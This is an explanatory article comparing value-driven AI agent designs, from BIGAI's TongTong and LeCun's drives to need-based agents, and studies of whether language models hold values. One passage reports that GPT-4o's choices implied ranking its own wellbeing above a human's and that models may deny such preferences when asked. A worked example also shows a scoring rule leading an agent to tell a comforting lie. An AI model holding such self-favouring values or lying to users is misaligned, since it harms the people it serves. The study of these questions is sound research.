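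Finally, the agent updates both selectors. If a skill keeps working well for some purpose, the skill selector favours it for that purpose, and the value selector can give more weight to values that bring high rewards. The paper gives no formula for either update. It identifies the difficulty as keeping the selectors stable without making them rigid, and leaves the solution to "sophisticated learning algorithms".

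| Module | Takes in | Produces | Where its parameters come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value selector | All values | Values that count now | Profile, partly innate and partly learned |
| Skill selector | All skills, selected values, scene | Skills to use | Learned |
| Graph generator | Scene, selected skills | Graph of the present scene | Learned from labelled scenes |
| Plan generator | Scene, selected skills, selected values | Graph of a better scene | A neural network, with no training method given |
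| Policy | Current state | Action | Learned from task rewards |

As the table shows, the later modules receive only the selected values, so a value that is off has no influence on the plan. He and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. If the hungry agent switches on sustenance alone, nothing in the formulas makes it turn off the gas afterwards, or keep a wet cloth away from a laptop on the counter. It may not notice the laptop, because the selected values also determine which skills it uses to look at the room. The value feedback also concerns the selected values, so the agent might never learn that it had neglected safety.

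The selector that decides whether safety is on changes with experience, and the framework has no rule that keeps safety on. Designers could solve this by keeping it on permanently.

### Three levels of values

He and colleagues sort values into three levels. V0 holds the individual's own interests, such as health, safety, satiety, pleasure, comfort and cleanliness. V+ holds values between individuals, including recognition, privacy, belonging, reputation, etiquette and responsibility. V++ holds collective values, such as democracy, civilisation and the rule of law.

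The agent's skills and graphs have matching levels. At the lowest level, the agent can move, see, understand language and record the objects around it. At the middle level, it can also estimate what other people feel and intend, and it includes those estimates in the graph. Suppose the refrigerator contains a stew that Ana is saving for her parents' visit. The lowest-level graph contains the stew, the middle-level graph also contains Ana and her plan, and the highest-level graph might also contain a house rule about shared food.

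An agent moves up a level once it has met its lower needs "sufficiently", though the paper sets no threshold. The order resembles the hierarchy of needs that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. It may be a fair account of how children develop, but it's a strange way to design a household robot, because the robot would look after its own comfort before it learned to care about anyone else's.

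The mathematics doesn't require this order, because an agent can start from any set of skills and values. Designers could build a robot that has responsibility from its first day and no interest in its own pleasure. They would then be using the (C, U, V) notation without the theory of development that comes with it.

### Where data comes back in

Even a simple kitchen allows a huge number of graphs. Ten objects make 90 ordered pairs, such as the pot on the stove and the stove on the pot. If the only relation is "is on", each pair either has it or doesn't, so there are 2⁹⁰ possible graphs, or about 10²⁷. Most are absurd, but no programmer could write rules for choosing the right one for every kitchen.

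He and colleagues therefore turn to neural networks. An object detector finds the objects and their positions, and a graph neural network, which is a network built to process linked items, works out the relations. Developers train both on large labelled datasets. For the graph generator, they look for the parameters θPG that minimise

(1/|D|) Σ loss(PG, PGGen(x, Uselect; θPG))

D is the dataset. Each example in it contains a scene, a set of selected skills and the graph that an agent drew for that scene. The loss measures how far the generated graph is from the agent's graph, and the formula averages this loss over all the examples. This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train the image classifiers that Zhu compared to parrots.

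The dataset also has to cover many points of view, because people read the same scene differently. He and colleagues call a system "cognitively complete" if, for every graph a person might reasonably form, some setting of θPG would generate it. This requirement is weak because the right setting only has to exist, even if training never finds it. A large enough network could meet it before any training. "Task completeness" is a much stronger requirement. A task-complete agent can find every future graph that would raise its values, along with a path to each. The paper defines both properties without showing that any system has them.

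Data probably matters even more to the plan generator. To learn what a better kitchen looks like, it needs examples of improvements or a lot of trial and error. If people supply the examples, the examples will reflect their values. A network trained on the kitchens of keen cooks would plan elaborate dinners whenever someone was hungry, whatever the designers had written under "sustenance".

The designers write by hand only the order of the modules, the signals that pass between them and the names of the initial values.

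### The equations

Since the agent keeps changing its own modules, He and colleagues ask where it will end up. They call this the "stopping problem", by analogy with the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever finish. They describe the agent by its parameters and write

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

The left side is the rate at which the parameters change, and Evo is whatever rule determines that rate. Nearly any smooth process fits this equation, such as the cooling of a cup of tea, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies Evo. The paper specifies Evo in three ways, each with well-known mathematics, but derives none of them from the value selector, the graph generator or any other part of an actual agent.

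The simplest choice is a linear rule, d(C, U, V)/dt = A(C, U, V), where A is a symmetric matrix, so any two parameters affect each other equally strongly. The eigenvalues of A are the growth rates of particular combinations of parameters. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the agent settles into a steady state.

To see how much this establishes, reduce the agent to two numbers. Let u be its cooking skill and v the importance it gives to good food, with

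du/dt = −u + cv

dv/dt = cu − v

In a simple model, u is how much an agent cares about food and v is how well it cooks. Each decays without the other, but they reinforce each other, because an agent that cares about food practises cooking, and one that cooks well comes to care more. If the constant c measures the strength of this reinforcement, then du/dt = −u + cv and dv/dt = cu − v, a system with eigenvalues −1 + c and −1 − c. If u and v both start at 1, each equals e^((c − 1)t) at time t, so they shrink when c is below 1 and grow when c is above 1. By time 10, both have fallen to about 0.007 if c is 0.5, or risen to about 148 if c is 1.5.

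So the theorem proves either that the agent converges or that it runs away, depending on the value of c. No experiment or design document establishes which value is right. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion about the agent comes entirely from the assumed value of c.

The convergent agent also oddly ends up with no cooking skill and no interest in food, because a linear rule of this kind always settles at zero when all its eigenvalues are negative. A sympathetic reader could treat u and v as distances from some sensible resting point. But someone would then have to choose that point, and the resting point for the values is what people want to know in the first place.

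The paper makes two mistakes about this case. It says that a non-negative eigenvalue makes the system diverge. But with c at exactly 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and −2, and u and v both settle at the average of their starting values. It also says that the system can oscillate if the eigenvalues include "complex elements", which a real symmetric matrix can't have. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d), the eigenvalues are

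(a + d)/2 ± √(((a − d)/2)² + b²)

The quantity under the root is a sum of squares, so it's never negative, and the same result holds for larger symmetric matrices.

Oscillation requires asymmetry. Suppose caring about food makes the agent practise, but eating well makes it care less, so that du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u. The eigenvalues are then imaginary, i and −i, and the agent alternates forever between enthusiasm and indifference. Real motives such as hunger often work like this, but the assumption of symmetry rules out such cycles.

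The second choice of Evo is diffusion on a graph, d(C, U, V)/dt = −L(C, U, V), in which linked quantities gradually even out. The two-number agent with c at 1 is the smallest example. He and colleagues don't say what the linked items are, and it's hard to see what it would mean for a skill to even out with a value. What they prove concerns calculation. If someone computes the state at time T in K equal steps, starting from z₀, the error is at most

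(T‖L‖‖z₀‖/2K)(e^(T‖L‖) − 1)

where ‖L‖ is the largest factor by which L can stretch a vector. For the two-number agent with u at 1, v at 0, T at 1 and ten steps, the bound is 0.64, while the actual error is about 0.02. More steps give a better answer, as they usually do with this standard method. The bound is useful to someone who already knows L.

In the third case the agent moves downhill on an "energy" F, so that d(C, U, V)/dt = −∇F. The gradient ∇F points in the direction in which F rises fastest. Therefore dF/dt = −‖∇F‖², so F never increases. The paper adds that, under a technical condition on the steepness of F near its minimum, the agent approaches the minimum exponentially fast, but the condition does not guarantee this rate. For a single parameter z with F = z⁴, the condition holds, but an agent that starts at z = 1 follows z = 1/√(1 + 8t), which is far slower than exponential.

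The last proposition deals with saddle points, where F curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, as at a mountain pass. Two agents that start a tiny distance apart along the downward direction can't both stay near the saddle point. He and colleagues use this to represent sudden jumps in an agent's values and abilities, but it can also give two nearly identical robots opposite values. Suppose F = (u² − v²)/2, where v is the weight a robot gives to people's comfort, measured from some neutral level. Then v grows as e^t, so a robot that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at about time 7, while one that starts at −0.001 reaches −1. No factory inspection would catch the initial difference.

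All three cases are downhill motion on an energy function, provided the links in the diffusion graph work equally in both directions. For the symmetric linear rule and diffusion, that function is quadratic. The paper's examples therefore don't cover agents whose skills and values influence each other unequally, which probably includes most agents anyone would build. To test whether Evo describes a real agent, researchers would have to record the agent's parameters during learning, fit Evo to part of the record and check whether it predicts the rest.

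### Predefined values that change

The call by He and colleagues for predefined values is hard to reconcile with their plan for V to grow through experience and imitation. Zhu leans towards values that grow within the agent rather than ones that someone predefines. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk he gave at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, he promises to discuss how morality and social norms "emerge from the CUV framework as a solution to AGI safety".

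The two positions are compatible if designers choose the starting values and the agent develops from there. How much control that gives designers depends on Evo. Suppose the two-number agent is at rest, with u and v at zero, and an engineer sets v to 1. With c at 0.5, v falls to 0.04 by time 5. With c at 1, u and v both settle at 0.5. With c at 1.5, v grows to about 6 by time 5, and any mistake in the edit grows with it.

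He and colleagues treat convergence as a basic test of a good learning algorithm. But convergence can make an agent harder to control, because an agent that always converges to the same point will end up there regardless of what its designers told it at the start. Parents have limited influence over their adult children for a similar reason, but children, unlike AI systems, are not sold as products.

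The equation also has no term for the people who live with the agent. Evo depends on C, U, V and time t, so a scolding, a new house rule or an engineer's correction can enter only through t. The linear, diffusion and gradient cases have no separate t, so they describe an agent that develops without outside influence. This is hard to reconcile with learning by imitation, which requires others to imitate.

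New values are also a problem, because a differential equation of this kind has a fixed number of variables and can't add a dimension such as "privacy" halfway through. The paper avoids this problem for skills by starting with a very long list of potential skills, most of them inactive. Designers could do the same for values. They would then know in advance everything the agent could come to value, which would help a lot with control, but the agent couldn't acquire a value that nobody had thought of.

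A mixed design looks more workable. Engineers could fix a few values, such as safety and honesty, keep them active in every cycle and let the others develop. An agent with, say, three fixed values and twenty flexible ones would still attend to more than one task, unlike the single-reward learners that He and colleagues criticise.

Keeping the weights fixed wouldn't be enough, though, because the graph generator learns what to notice in a scene. If it stops recording the toddler on the kitchen floor, safety can keep its full weight and still have no effect on where the agent puts the boiling pan. Engineers would have to repeat their tests after each round of learning, with a toddler, or a doll standing in for one, in the room.

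### TongTong

BIGAI presents TongTong, a simulated little girl, as the working example of the (C, U, V) framework. The ICLR abstract describes the agent as based on this framework and driven by its own value system, with desires and goals that generate plans and actions. It also calls TongTong "self-conscious" but does not say what evidence would show this.

TongTong's world has grown in stages. Zhu described them in a conversation with the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, and Geopolitechs' newsletter post *What is AGI* reproduces his account. The world began as a small room with toys on a table, where TongTong learned to pick things up, move them and stack them. Next came a larger room with space to walk, dance and turn somersaults. Then came a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, parents and grandparents, and later a younger brother called Tian Tian. BIGAI then added a kindergarten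 and a community, and most recently a town.

This sequence roughly parallels the three levels of values, from the agent's own body to the family and then to society. But by Zhu's account, the researchers made each expansion themselves, giving TongTong a brother and sending it to kindergarten. The history therefore doesn't show that an agent moves to the next level because it has satisfied its earlier needs.

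By March 2025, BIGAI had a version 2.0, which Global Times (2025) described as comparable to a child of five or six and able to serve as a "brain" for robots. Version 3.0 followed a year later at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing. Before the forum, the Beijing government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) billed version 3.0 as the world's first general intelligent agent.

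The fullest public description of that release is in World Journal's *Zhongguancun Forum Closes* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report that draws on Hong Kong's Wen Wei Po. The new version can distinguish the three-dimensional virtual space it inhabits from flat video of the real world. It plans complex tasks by itself and changes its plans when its surroundings change. In long conversations, it is said to express consistent values and a consistent worldview, recognise the other speaker's mood and intentions, and steer the discussion according to its own personality.

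TongTong's new home, AI Town, covers 12 square kilometres. It has more than 2,000 kinds of object that TongTong can handle, at least a hundred detailed interiors, and other agents with different identities. In the demonstration, TongTong searched for a pet cat's owner by walking through the streets and asking the agents it met. Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, told reporters that if someone moves an object or starts a conversation, TongTong immediately reasons about the change and generates new tasks and routes. When it has several tasks waiting, it ranks them by their importance and its own value judgments, without human intervention.

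In the framework, the value selector should be responsible for the ranking and the plan generator for the new routes. World Journal doesn't report which value dimensions were active during the search or how the ranking changes when someone edits one of them. The cat search is also a weak demonstration of self-motivation, because someone else gave TongTong the task. A stronger demonstration would be to leave a lost cat in the street without telling TongTong about it and see whether TongTong stopped.

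At the same event, BIGAI released Tong Brain, a control system for physical robots that it developed after using TongTong for data training. Huang Siyuan, who heads BIGAI's centre for embodied robotics, said it applies TongTong's core technology to many types of robot through a shared cognitive architecture and a platform for collecting data and training in simulation. He expects it to help robots in homes, factories, health care and education, partly by generating training data from which they can generalise to new situations. One practical use of BIGAI's value-driven agent is therefore to help produce training data for other machines.

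## What other architectures put goals or values at the centre?

In the (C, U, V) framework, experience can change what an agent values. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, instead proposed an agent with unchanging basic drives in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper on how machines might learn as efficiently as animals. Its designers set these drives, but the agent learns nearly everything it knows about the world.

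### A fixed cost and a learned world model

LeCun's agent tries to keep one number low. He calls it the energy and describes it as the agent's discomfort. For any state s of the world, it has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, or the agent's discomfort at that moment. It is a weighted sum of drives that designers write by hand, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …. LeCun's suggested drives for a robot include avoiding a low battery, dangerous heat and too much force on its body, as well as curiosity and a dislike of seeing people in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a drive to avoid breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour.

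TC is the critic, a network that predicts future intrinsic costs. The agent stores past states and their intrinsic costs in memory. In training, it retrieves an old state s and a later state s′ and adjusts the critic to reduce the error (IC(s′) − TC(s))². If the robot's battery tends to run out an hour after it passes up the charger, the critic learns to predict a high cost for passing up the charger. The critic is close to a value function in reinforcement learning, but it predicts costs instead of rewards.

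The agent chooses actions by predicting their results. One module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost. It adjusts the sequence until the total stops falling, carries out the first action or two, then observes the world again and makes a new plan.

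Planning like this is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. In LeCun's design, the agent therefore trains another network to copy the actions that planning produced. It can then act from habit, without using the world model or the cost. The kitchen robot could learn to wipe tables this way, but a habit learned on empty tables wouldn't account for a laptop.

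LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Its drives are immutable, but a module called the configurator sets their weights so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. Suppose the robot has one drive against mess and another against damage. Wiping around the laptop would leave 0.1 of mess and 0.4 of damage risk, while moving the laptop first would take longer and leave 0.2 of mess but no risk. With both weights at 1, the totals are 0.5 and 0.2, so the robot moves the laptop. If the configurator cuts the weight on damage to 0.2, the total for wiping around the laptop falls to 0.18, so the robot does that instead, although neither drive has changed. Designers could prevent this by giving some drives a minimum weight.

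As in the (C, U, V) framework, a drive has no effect on anything the agent fails to perceive. A battery gauge is easy to wire up, but a drive against people's pain needs a network that can recognise signs of pain, such as a wince. The blog post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could lead to the controllable and kind AI that LeCun hopes for only if somebody solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost.

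Researchers have since made more progress on the world model than on the drives. Their models mostly use LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. With no further training, the model used robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects. So a design built around explicit drives still depends on a great deal of data.

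LeCun also wanted a hierarchy of world models, with the higher levels planning further ahead. In January, *VJEPA* (2026) still described this as a blueprint with no concrete training objective or learning algorithm. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, supplied one that October in *H-JEPA* (2026). The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the level that moves the body. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level version used less computing power to plan. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%, though results varied a lot between runs. Three levels also did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were short and left the model with only 58% of the usual training data.

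In these robot and maze experiments, the cost is the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image that somebody supplies, with no term for hunger, curiosity or sympathy. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) came closest to LeCun's critic in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*. They trained a model so that the distance between two embeddings reflects the cost of getting from one state to the other, which improved planning on simple control tasks. These experiments therefore support LeCun's ideas about prediction and planning but barely test his fixed drives.

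The H-JEPA experiments also suggest a problem for anyone who adds safety drives later, because the higher levels lose details that they can't predict. In one test, a second object moved around the rooms and occasionally jumped somewhere at random. Its position faded from the higher levels, while the agent's own position stayed clear. Losing such details makes planning more efficient, but toddlers and cats are also unpredictable, so their positions may fade too. The lowest level still represents them, but it chooses its actions by comparing results in the embedding of the level above. A drive to avoid collisions would probably have to read the lowest level directly.

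It would also be hard for people to check. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, lists as a drawback of JEPA models that they don't show their predictions in a form people can read. An engineer could read LeCun's list of drives but not the predictions the agent applies them to.

### Needs with set points

LeCun's agent always prefers less discomfort. In an older family of designs, each need has a target level, and the agent acts when the need strays from it, like a thermostat. These designs began with the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, which Joscha Bach developed into a model called MicroPsi. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes an early trial from Cai Zhenhua's 2011 doctoral thesis, in which he gave the model to simple agents exploring a simulated 3D world.

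According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), MicroPsi's needs all act at once, each with its own weight. An agent can care about company before satisfying its hunger, so this design avoids the (C, U, V) framework's progression from selfish to social values.

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt this tradition to chatbots. Their agent has no body to feed. Its needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, good relations with the user, care for the user and legitimacy, which covers ethical and safety limits. The strength of each urge is

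u = ω · φ(t − n)

Here t is the target, n the present level, ω the importance of the need, and φ a curve that is flat for small gaps and steep for large ones. With one such curve, φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), a gap of 0.2 gives an urge of 0.05 and a gap of 0.8 gives 0.95, so a gap four times as wide produces an urge about twenty times as strong. (Mikeda and Goertzel call n the deficit, but then the urge would weaken as the need grew, so n has to be the present level for the formula to work.)

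The urges set six "modulators", which affect how the agent thinks but not its goals. Arousal, the sum of the urges, controls speed, and another modulator controls how much detail the agent considers. The agent then picks an abstract act, such as clarifying, empathising, searching or staying silent, before putting it into words. If a student arrives in distress, the agent's need to care for the student rises sharply, and it might choose to empathise and then guide the student's breathing. An engineer can look up the act and the needs behind it to see why the agent chose it.

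In an emergency, the agent leans towards whatever serves its most pressing need. With more time, it scores each act against all its goals:

Score(a) = Σ wᵢ · (average support for a under goal i) · Π(1 − Dᵢₖ(a))

The average is a geometric mean, so strong support on one point can't hide a failure on another. The D terms are objections scored from 0 to 1. Mikeda and Goertzel want these to work almost as vetoes, especially on legitimacy and safety.

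As written, each objection cancels only the points from its own goal, so even a total objection doesn't veto an action. Suppose three goals, care, competence and legitimacy, each have a weight of 1, and the agent is considering a comforting lie. The lie gets 0.9 for care, 0.9 for seeming competent and, because of a total objection, 0 for legitimacy, for a total of 1.8. The truth gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of 1.7, so the agent lies. To get a veto, designers would have to multiply the whole score by the objection term.

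Above all this is MetaMo, a framework from 2025 that limits how fast the agent's motives can change. It has two opposing "overgoals": individuation, which favours staying the same, and transcendence, which favours exploring and adapting. It also requires that if F updates the agent's motivational state, then for any two states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c below 1

where d is the distance between states. With c at 0.8 and ε at 0.01, two copies of an agent that start a distance of 1 apart will eventually be within 0.05 of each other, provided they go through the same events. Small disturbances therefore fade instead of growing. Mikeda and Goertzel admit that they haven't finished connecting this guarantee to their scoring rule. They also say that their design is not a complete implemented system, and they report no experiments.

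Set points are still attractive because they let an agent stop once it has done enough. Mikeda and Goertzel don't want an agent that tries to maximise care for the user forever, "like some pathological caretaker". Similarly, a robot with a target level of tidiness has less reason to tip the table over for a perfect score. But tipping the table would also reach the target, so the robot still needs another reason not to do it.

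### Language models with desires and values

A quicker way to build an agent with motives is to add the motives to a language model, which has already learned a lot about how people behave. Most researchers who do this want to simulate people for games or social science. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gives simulated characters emotions, basic needs such as hunger and energy, and degrees of closeness to one another. In *Towards Humanoid*, one module turns a character's stored values into long-term goals, while another adjusts individual actions to meet basic needs.

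*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (2024) tests whether desires can replace assigned tasks. Its agent, D2A, has 11 desires, each scored from 0 to 10. The scores decay over time, so a character that has eaten gets hungry again. At each step, a language model proposes three activities, estimates how each would affect the desires, and picks the best. Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires are only text in a prompt, with no lasting deficits behind them. This criticism seems unfair because D2A keeps a decaying score for every desire, although the language model decides how much a meal or a phone call raises it.

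The researchers used a text-based simulator to compare D2A with three other language-model agents (ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob), which work from goals, a character description or both. GPT-4o and human annotators judged which agent's sequence of daily activities was more natural, coherent and plausible, and both favoured D2A.

Looking human to a judge is a weak test. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model used as a judge has much the same biases as the agent it is judging, so it may praise an absurdly aggressive reply as a good portrayal of an irritable person. D2A's use of human annotators answers part of this objection, though people can also mistake an exaggerated portrayal for an accurate one.

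Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an office worker. They told GPT-4o to play an IT professional with a score of 0.9 for self-direction and a hedonism score that varied between runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The character had spent a long day debugging and had eaten chips for lunch and a heavy burger for dinner. He could go to the gym, eat again, sleep or meet friends at a bar. GPT-4o chose the gym 93% of the time when hedonism was 0.6, and almost always when it was 0.5 or below. Most people who have had such a day will doubt that a real worker would choose the gym so often, but this is only an illustration because no real workers took the test.

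To test the agents, Zhang and colleagues collected 1.1 million records from 15,571 people, consisting of Yelp reviews, Reddit comments and visits logged on Foursquare. They set aside a tenth of the people and had each agent predict what those people did. To measure values, they used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which has ten dimensions, including security, benevolence, power and hedonism. A software tool called GPV inferred each person's score on every dimension from what the person had written or done.

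In their own agent, Context-Value-Action (CVA), a language model (Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained further on the records) proposes several actions for a person with a given value profile. A separate network, the Value Verifier, trained on real examples, scores how well each action fits the profile and the situation. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action.

The main comparisons were with prompted agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One simply played the person. The others also reasoned about the person's values in rounds. In each round, the model proposed two more actions, rated all the candidates by how well they fitted the values, and kept the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen with the extra training but no verifier.

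| Agent | Yelp rating correct | Reddit attitude correct | Next type of place correct | Spread of values, compared with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 35% | 40% | 5% | 10% too wide |
| Prompted reasoning, 4 rounds | 42% | 31% | 2% | 41% too narrow |
| Qwen with extra training | 43% | 52% | 23% | 19% too wide |
| CVA | 47% | 53% | 32% | 1% too wide |

CVA did best on most of these measures, but the reasoning agents were slightly better at predicting the sentiment of Yelp reviews (38% to CVA's 36%). Most of the improvement came from data. Training Qwen on the records raised its accuracy on Yelp ratings from 22% to 43%, and the verifier added another four points. The verifier seems to have mattered more for predicting where people would go next and for matching the spread of their values.

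More reasoning made the simulated population less like a real one, mainly because its members' values became more alike. Averaged over the ten dimensions, the spread of their values was 107% of the real spread with no rounds of reasoning, 76% after one round, 65% after two, 59% after four and 51% after eight. Zhang and colleagues call this polarisation because the average positions also moved away from neutral, but that movement was small, averaging 0.09 after eight rounds on a scale from −1 to 1.

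The narrowing varied by value. After eight rounds, the prompted agents' spread was 1% of the real spread for benevolence but 126% for conformity. The breakdown by value doesn't cover CVA, and an average can hide errors that cancel out, so CVA's near-perfect average of 1% should be treated with caution. GPV also both labelled the values in CVA's training data and measured the results, which may give CVA an advantage.

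"Reasoning" here means repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring candidate, which pushes towards extremes by itself, so the result doesn't show that thinking about values makes a language model extreme. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three candidates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 17 considered after eight rounds is about 1.8 above it. If the model gives its highest scores to the most stereotyped behaviour, more rounds will find more of it. CVA also picks the highest-scoring candidate, but its scorer learned from people. The published comparison changes the language model and the scorer together, so researchers could test whether the scorer explains the difference by pairing the trained verifier with GPT-4o-mini and the prompted scorer with the trained Qwen.

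CVA is also value-driven in a limited sense. It reproduces what people with given values do, including being rude on Reddit. A household robot built this way would act as Ana or Ben does on an average day, though they might want it to behave better than they do.

### Choosing rules by the values they promote

Designers can also put values into the rules of the place where agents meet, such as a rule against robots carrying boiling water through a building's corridors. Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, call the general method value engineering. Designers choose the values that matter for a particular system and the people it affects. They turn each value into something measurable and find rules that could promote it. Then they simulate the agents' behaviour under each set of rules and assess how well the results satisfy the values.

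Noriega and Plaza give the example of a city's water use, without figures. Suppose the city has 100 households of equal size. Sixty have gardens and use 200 litres per person a day, and 40 poorer ones use 120, so the average is 168. The council cares about sustainability and fairness. The sustainability score is 1 if the average is 140 litres or less and falls linearly to 0 at 180. The fairness score is the share of households that get at least 100 litres per person a day.

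One proposed rule doubles the price of water. In the simulation, the households with gardens cut their use to 180 litres and the poorer households cut theirs to 80. Another rule requires water-saving taps, which the city pays for, and everyone's use falls by 15%.

| Rule | Average use (litres) | Sustainability | Fairness | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 168 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
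| Double the price | 140 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Water-saving taps | 142.8 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The taps score higher if the two values count equally. If sustainability has weight w and fairness 1 − w, doubling the price scores 0.6 + 0.4w and the taps score 1 − 0.07w, so doubling the price scores higher only when w is above about 0.85. The council can debate in public what w should be.

The definition of fairness matters more than its weight, though. If the council defines fairness as everyone paying the same price per litre, both rules score 1 for fairness, and doubling the price scores higher overall if sustainability has any weight. The value is still called fairness, but the poorer households are now down to 80 litres. Noriega and Plaza list how to validate such interpretations as an open research question. They also propose assessing each rule's costs and how acceptable it is to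 each group, which would at least show the council that 40 households had a complaint.

Data matters here too, because the comparison depends on how households respond to the rules. If poorer households had cut their use only to 105 litres when the price doubled, nobody would have fallen below the minimum. Noriega and Plaza say designers need to calibrate their simulation before using it to choose a policy.

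This method is attractive partly because the agents don't have to share the values. A household can save water because of the price without caring about sustainability, and a rule can restrict a robot even if nobody can read its neural network. But Noriega and Plaza assume that only actions complying with the rules can affect the system. This is realistic for an online marketplace, where software can block a forbidden bid. In a building, a robot can carry boiling water through the corridor even if the rules forbid it, so somebody has to catch the violation or build the robot to obey.

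### The designs compared

| Design | Who sets the values? | Fixed or learned? | One number or several? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Designers write the drives | Drives fixed, weights adjustable, critic learned | Several drives, added into one cost | World models and planners work in simulation and on robot arms, with goals that people supply |
| Mikeda and Goertzel's agent | Designers choose the needs and targets | Needs chosen in advance, habits learned | Several needs, one score for each act | No experiments |
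| D2A | Designers choose 11 desires | List fixed, scores change as the agent acts | Several | GPT-4o and human judges preferred it to three other agents |
| CVA | GPV infers them from a person's records | Ten dimensions fixed, their link to action learned | Ten values, one score for fit | Closer than its rivals to real behaviour on most measures |
| Value engineering by norms | Designers and the people affected | Chosen for each system, open to revision | One score per value, combined to compare rules | A worked-out method for water policy, without figures |

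## Do systems trained on data have values, and can written principles shape them?

Nobody gives an ordinary chatbot a list of drives or needs, and Zhu says that today's large models have no inner motive. Their answers still favor some options over others. If someone asks a chatbot whether to take a better job or stay near an ill parent, its advice will give more weight to one side, although no engineer specified how much. To find out whether such leanings form a set of values, researchers have made language models choose between outcomes many thousands of times and checked whether the choices are consistent.

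### A utility for every outcome

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of how the world might be, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which the models preferred, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked in both orders and combined the answers.

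They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and adjusted the numbers to fit the recorded choices. Their formula allows for occasional inconsistency by letting the utility vary a little from one question to the next. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first 84% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices the researchers left out of the fitting, one ranking explains most of the model's choices.

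The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Their choices also formed fewer cycles like the one in the three housemates' majority preferences, which no set of utilities can describe. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

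The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between human lives. For N lives in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

with a separate a and b for each country. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, but b is 2.3 higher for the second. Then N lives in the first country match one life in the second when ln N = 2.3, which makes N about 10. GPT-4o's choices implied roughly this rate between the United States and Japan, with ten American lives worth one Japanese life. They also implied that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks it outright. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

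### Changing the question

The denials may deserve more weight than that. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o had to lean towards one country in each pair, and it again favoured some countries over others. When the scale included a neutral midpoint, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

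Smaller changes to a prompt also affected the models' answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries where people had answered the same questions. In a simulated hiring task, the models compared cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the result on three of the six cultural dimensions.

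The neutral answers don't settle what GPT-4o values. A model trained to avoid offensive statements might choose "No preference" whenever it can, even if it favors one option when forced to pick, and people sometimes do the same. If the fitted curves are right, the forced choices also weren't just tie-breaks, because GPT-4o would give up more lives in one country for fewer in another. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates, so their results don't fully explain that finding. Still, a preference that appears under one way of asking and vanishes under another is a poor guide to what the model will do in a third situation.

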